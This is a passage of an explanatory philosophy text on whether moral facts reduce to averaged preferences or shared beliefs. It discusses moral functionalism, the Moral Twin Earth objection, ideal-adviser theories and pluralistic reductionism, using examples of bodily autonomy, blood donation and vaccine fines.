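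The three earlier readings of autonomy (no touching without consent, full control, no heavy burdens) all fit the belief that forcing David Shimp to give marrow would have violated his autonomy. If people also believe that banning abortion violates autonomy and that fining people who refuse a vaccine doesn't, only the reading about heavy burdens fits. But suppose they also believe that a stranger who strokes a woman's hair on a bus violates her autonomy. The stranger doesn't impose a heavy burden on her, so none of the three readings fits all four beliefs, and people have to look for a fourth reading or give up one of their beliefs.

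Jackson and Pettit say that what matters is *mature folk morality*, the theory people would converge on after dropping attitudes that don't survive reflection and removing contradictions. Moral functionalism therefore differs from averaging specifications, which keeps everybody's first answers. It looks for the best fit, so it can reject an answer that most people give if that answer clashes with the rest of what they believe. The law that permits four of Rossi's six reasons for an abortion might be an accurate average, but it would be a poor candidate for mature folk morality. An average of specifications would be at most a first estimate of where people might end up.

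### Will people converge?

Jackson and Pettit admit that people may not converge, but they point out that many people who write about ethics must expect to convince somebody. This shows only that ethicists are hopeful. A lawyer also argues a case without expecting to convince the other side's lawyer.

Jackson and Pettit accept that if convergence fails, there may be several mature moralities that overlap a great deal, and some apparent moral disagreements will turn out to be merely verbal. Two people arguing about vaccine mandates, for example, might each be right about the thing they call "autonomy". Gallie's essentially contested concepts would work the same way.

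The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons think this is a fatal weakness in such theories. Their argument adapts a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. When people there say "Water isn't H₂O", they don't contradict us, because their word "water" refers to a different liquid.

Horgan and Timmons's *Moral Twin Earth* replaces "water" with "right". According to Levy's *Moore on Twin Earth*, their target was Richard Boyd's view that a moral term refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example that maximising happiness might regulate our use of "right". Suppose that on Twin Earth a different property regulates its use, such as obeying certain rules whatever the consequences. We say that lying to save a life is right, and people there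 say it isn't. If Boyd is correct, we and they are talking about different properties and so don't disagree, but Horgan and Timmons think it is obvious that we do.

They later used the argument against Jackson in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009). We can apply it to bodily autonomy by supposing that our mature beliefs fit the reading about full control and Twin Earth's fit the reading about heavy burdens. An Earth doctor says that a fine for refusing a vaccine violates autonomy, and a Twin Earth doctor says that it doesn't. According to moral functionalism, both statements are true. But if the two doctors had to run a hospital together, they would think they were disagreeing.

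Jackson and Pettit answer that every theory of moral language faces the same question. Linguists have to find out whether an English speaker means by "morally good" what a Croatian speaker means by "moralno dobro", and no theory can guarantee in advance that the meanings match. That is true, but Horgan and Timmons can accept it, because they object that moral functionalism gives the wrong answer in a case where we already know how each side uses its words.

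A functionalist could also say that the doctors disagree about what to do. One wants the hospital to fine people and the other doesn't. This explains why they argue, but it means the facts about autonomy don't settle their argument.

Ideal-adviser theories face the same problem if each planet has its own advisers, and *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* includes theories that define value by people's dispositions among the argument's targets. A theory that treated everyone on both planets as one community would avoid the problem, because "right" would refer to the same thing in both places. But the more varied the advisers are, the less often they will be unanimous. Under the Unanimity Rule, fining people who refuse vaccines might then be neither better nor worse than not fining them.

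Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, while Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The worry would remain without the thought experiment, since campaigners on Earth seem to use "bodily autonomy" in different ways and still think they are contradicting each other.

### Could a majority make cruelty right?

In a country where nearly everyone believed that bodily autonomy doesn't protect prisoners from medical experiments, a ministry that averaged specifications would conclude that the experiments don't violate autonomy. A ministry that averaged preferences would approve them if enough people wanted the results. A minister who treated averaging as a fair procedure, or the average as evidence of what is right, could still think the experiments were wrong. A reductionist, who holds that moral facts are facts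 about an average, could think so only if some other average determined what is wrong.

Ideal-adviser theorists say that it is. People who understood what the prisoners suffer, and cared about them as much as about anyone else, would probably oppose the experiments. But some might not, because an adviser could impartially believe that criminals deserve to suffer, and accept that she would too if she committed a crime. Under the Unanimity Rule, the experiments would not be worse than leaving the prisoners alone if there were even one such adviser. She would be outvoted under majority rule, but so would a single humane adviser in a harsh population. Adler's account implies that if the advisers' idealised preferences had been different, the moral facts could have been different too.

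Functionalists can also reply that our beliefs settle which property our word "cruel" refers to, but whether an experiment has that property may have nothing to do with what anyone thinks. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Luke Muehlhauser makes a similar point about Sam Harris's definition of "better" as what tends to maximise the wellbeing of conscious creatures. Even if the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed everyone into approving of torture, torturing Jews still wouldn't have increased average wellbeing.

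This works against other people's cruelty, including our descendants', but it doesn't help if our own network of beliefs is cruel. A citizen of the imagined country who applied moral functionalism to her neighbours' beliefs might correctly conclude that, in their language, the experiments violate nobody's autonomy. She would be wrong only if their mature morality differed from their current beliefs.

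### Are the ideal conditions already moral?

A reduction has to describe the ideal conditions without moral words, and "impartial" sounds like a moral word. Adler answers that "impartial" may be a moral word and still refer to a psychological state, as "morally good" does on his theory. Psychologists could then study that state, and we could ask what people in it would prefer.

It is hard to say which state this is. One adviser might give every human being equal concern and ignore animals. Another might include animals, and a third might give extra concern to whoever is worst off. All three could claim to be impartial, but they would give different advice. To choose between them, we seem to need a view about who deserves concern, which is what we wanted the advisers to tell us.

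Jackson and Pettit have a similar problem. They say that people will drop the attitudes they "rightly realize need to be jettisoned". If "rightly" is a moral word here, their account of moral terms presupposes one. They could leave the word out and define mature folk morality as whatever people would in fact believe after enough debate. But then mature folk morality might be worse than what people started with, because they were tired or because the best speakers won.

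In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises this dilemma about the gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* explains the modern version. If God commands what is right because he knows it is right, there is a standard of rightness apart from his commands. If there is no such standard, it is unclear why his commands have any special authority. Ideal advisers have at least some claim to authority because they resemble us. Ana has more reason to listen to a better-informed version of herself than to a powerful stranger.

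### Who belongs to the population?

The advisers could be all persons, all human beings or the members of one society. Adler assumes that they are people who actually exist, because he finds it plausible that actual people's preferences determine the actual moral facts. For simplicity, he ignores how what we do now affects who will exist. But a law on blood donation may last for a century, and most of the people it affects may not have been born yet. It is also unclear whether a patient with advanced dementia has idealised preferences and, if so, whether they are those she had before her illness.

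Choosing one society makes agreement more likely, but it makes moral facts depend on where people happen to live. Smith has a related objection to letting each person's idealised desires settle what is desirable for that person. A person's starting desires are an accident, and she might have had others that would have led to different idealised desires. Smith thinks that if she reflects on this, her starting desires will seem too arbitrary to give her reasons. The same objection could apply to the starting desires of a whole society.

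The population is easier to identify under moral functionalism, because it is everyone who uses the words with the same meaning, and linguists could identify them without making any moral judgement. But these people may have excluded others from the discussions that shaped their shared beliefs. If slave owners wrote most of a country's laws and sermons, its shared beliefs about autonomy may reflect what was convenient for them, and the slaves' children will have learned the word "autonomy" from those beliefs.

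### Voting on how to vote

Someone also has to justify the rule for averaging. It may seem natural to let people vote on it. Suppose seven people are choosing between the mean, the median and unanimity:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mean | Median | Unanimity |
| 2 | Median | Unanimity | Mean |
| 2 | Unanimity | Median | Mean |

If they count only first choices, the mean wins with three votes. If they compare the rules two at a time, the median beats the mean four to three and beats unanimity five to two. So they first have to decide how to count the votes. They could vote on that, but they would have to decide how to count that vote too, and so on without end.

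A country can stop this regress by following its constitution or customs, which is enough if the aim is a procedure that people will accept. A reductionist needs more, because they claim that one rule fixes the moral facts whether or not anyone accepts it.

Adler would say that nobody needs to vote on the rule. He regards it as something like a law of nature, which connects facts about preferences to facts about goodness much as a chemical law describes what happens when we put salt in water. We discover such laws rather than choose them. This stops the regress but leaves the question of how to discover the rule. Chemists can taste or measure the water, but Adler tests his rules largely against ordinary moral talk, as when he says that nobody expects a health policy to affect whether happiness or liberty is better. That is close to Jackson and Pettit's method of asking what people believe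 about "better" and looking for whatever fits those beliefs. A reduction to combined preferences may therefore have to get its rule from the same shared moral beliefs that the rival reduction starts from.

The scale for comparing people's preferences raises the same issue. Hull (1997) argues in *How to Derive Morality from Hume's Maxim* that we can learn from science how much weight people's preferences get in practice, but that how much they ought to get is a moral question. Karni and Weymark likewise called their 0-to-1 scale a normative judgement. A reductionist can reply that "the highest total on the 0-to-1 scale" contains no moral words, so he can use it as the description in a reduction. He makes a moral judgement only when he explains why rightness is that total and not the highest total on some other scale. But unless he can explain this, he has only applied the word "rightness"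 to one of many facts about people's preferences.

Functionalists also need a rule for what counts as the "best fit." They have to decide whether a theory that fits nearly everybody's beliefs fairly well is better than one that fits most people's beliefs perfectly, and how much simplicity counts. Goertzel left similar questions open when he proposed combining people's goals and beliefs.

### Using several reductions at once

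Muehlhauser thinks much of this argument is unnecessary. A tree that falls in a forest with nobody there makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience. Once we say which we mean, nothing is left to argue about. He suggests treating moral words the same way. People use "right" to mean different things, and several definitions can be useful for different purposes.

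The blood-donation law is wrong if "right" means "favoured by the mean preference", where it scored −0.047, and right if "right" means "favoured by the average specifications and weights", where it scored +0.053. These statements don't conflict, and anyone can check both by arithmetic. Moore's question, "but is it right?", also loses its force, because someone who has said what she means by "right" can answer by repeating her definition.

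Muehlhauser thinks a definition fails if it refers to something that doesn't exist. Defining "sound" as fairies flying through the air fails for this reason, and he says the same of defining "ought" by the approval of a just and loving God, since he thinks no God exists. A definition based on what all ideal advisers would agree on would fail in the same way if they agreed on nothing.

The ministry still has to pass or reject the law, and it can't decide which to do from two true statements that use "right" with different meanings. Muehlhauser recognises this problem and imagines Alex, who wants to do what is right but isn't sure what she means by the word. Asking her for a definition doesn't help, so he thinks we would have to study how her mind produces the question, though he admits that nobody yet knows how to do this in detail. He also doubts that a short definition will ever capture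 what people mean by "good", because human values are too complicated. If so, both averages are at best rough substitutes for what Alex wants to know.

### The average as evidence

Moral realists, in Heathwood's sense, hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or would think. They can still treat an average as evidence about those facts, but they have no reason to weight everyone equally. Adler points out that equal weights make sense if people's preferences constitute the moral facts. If preferences are only evidence, some people may be better judges than others.

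Realists might also prefer averaging specifications, for the same reason that premise-based voting sometimes gets more verdicts right. People judge one thing at a time, which leaves out influences such as Ben's fear of needles. But an average over many people is reliable only if they make different mistakes. In 1803, a survey of British doctors might have shown near-unanimous support for hiding bad news from patients, because they had all learned the practice from one another.

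To know how far to trust an average, a realist would want to check it against something else. No instrument measures what autonomy requires, so a realist can check one set of moral judgements only against others, such as those of people who have thought longer or who have less to gain. This doesn't show that realism is false, but it means that a realist who calls an average good evidence is relying on a prior judgement about whose opinions to trust.
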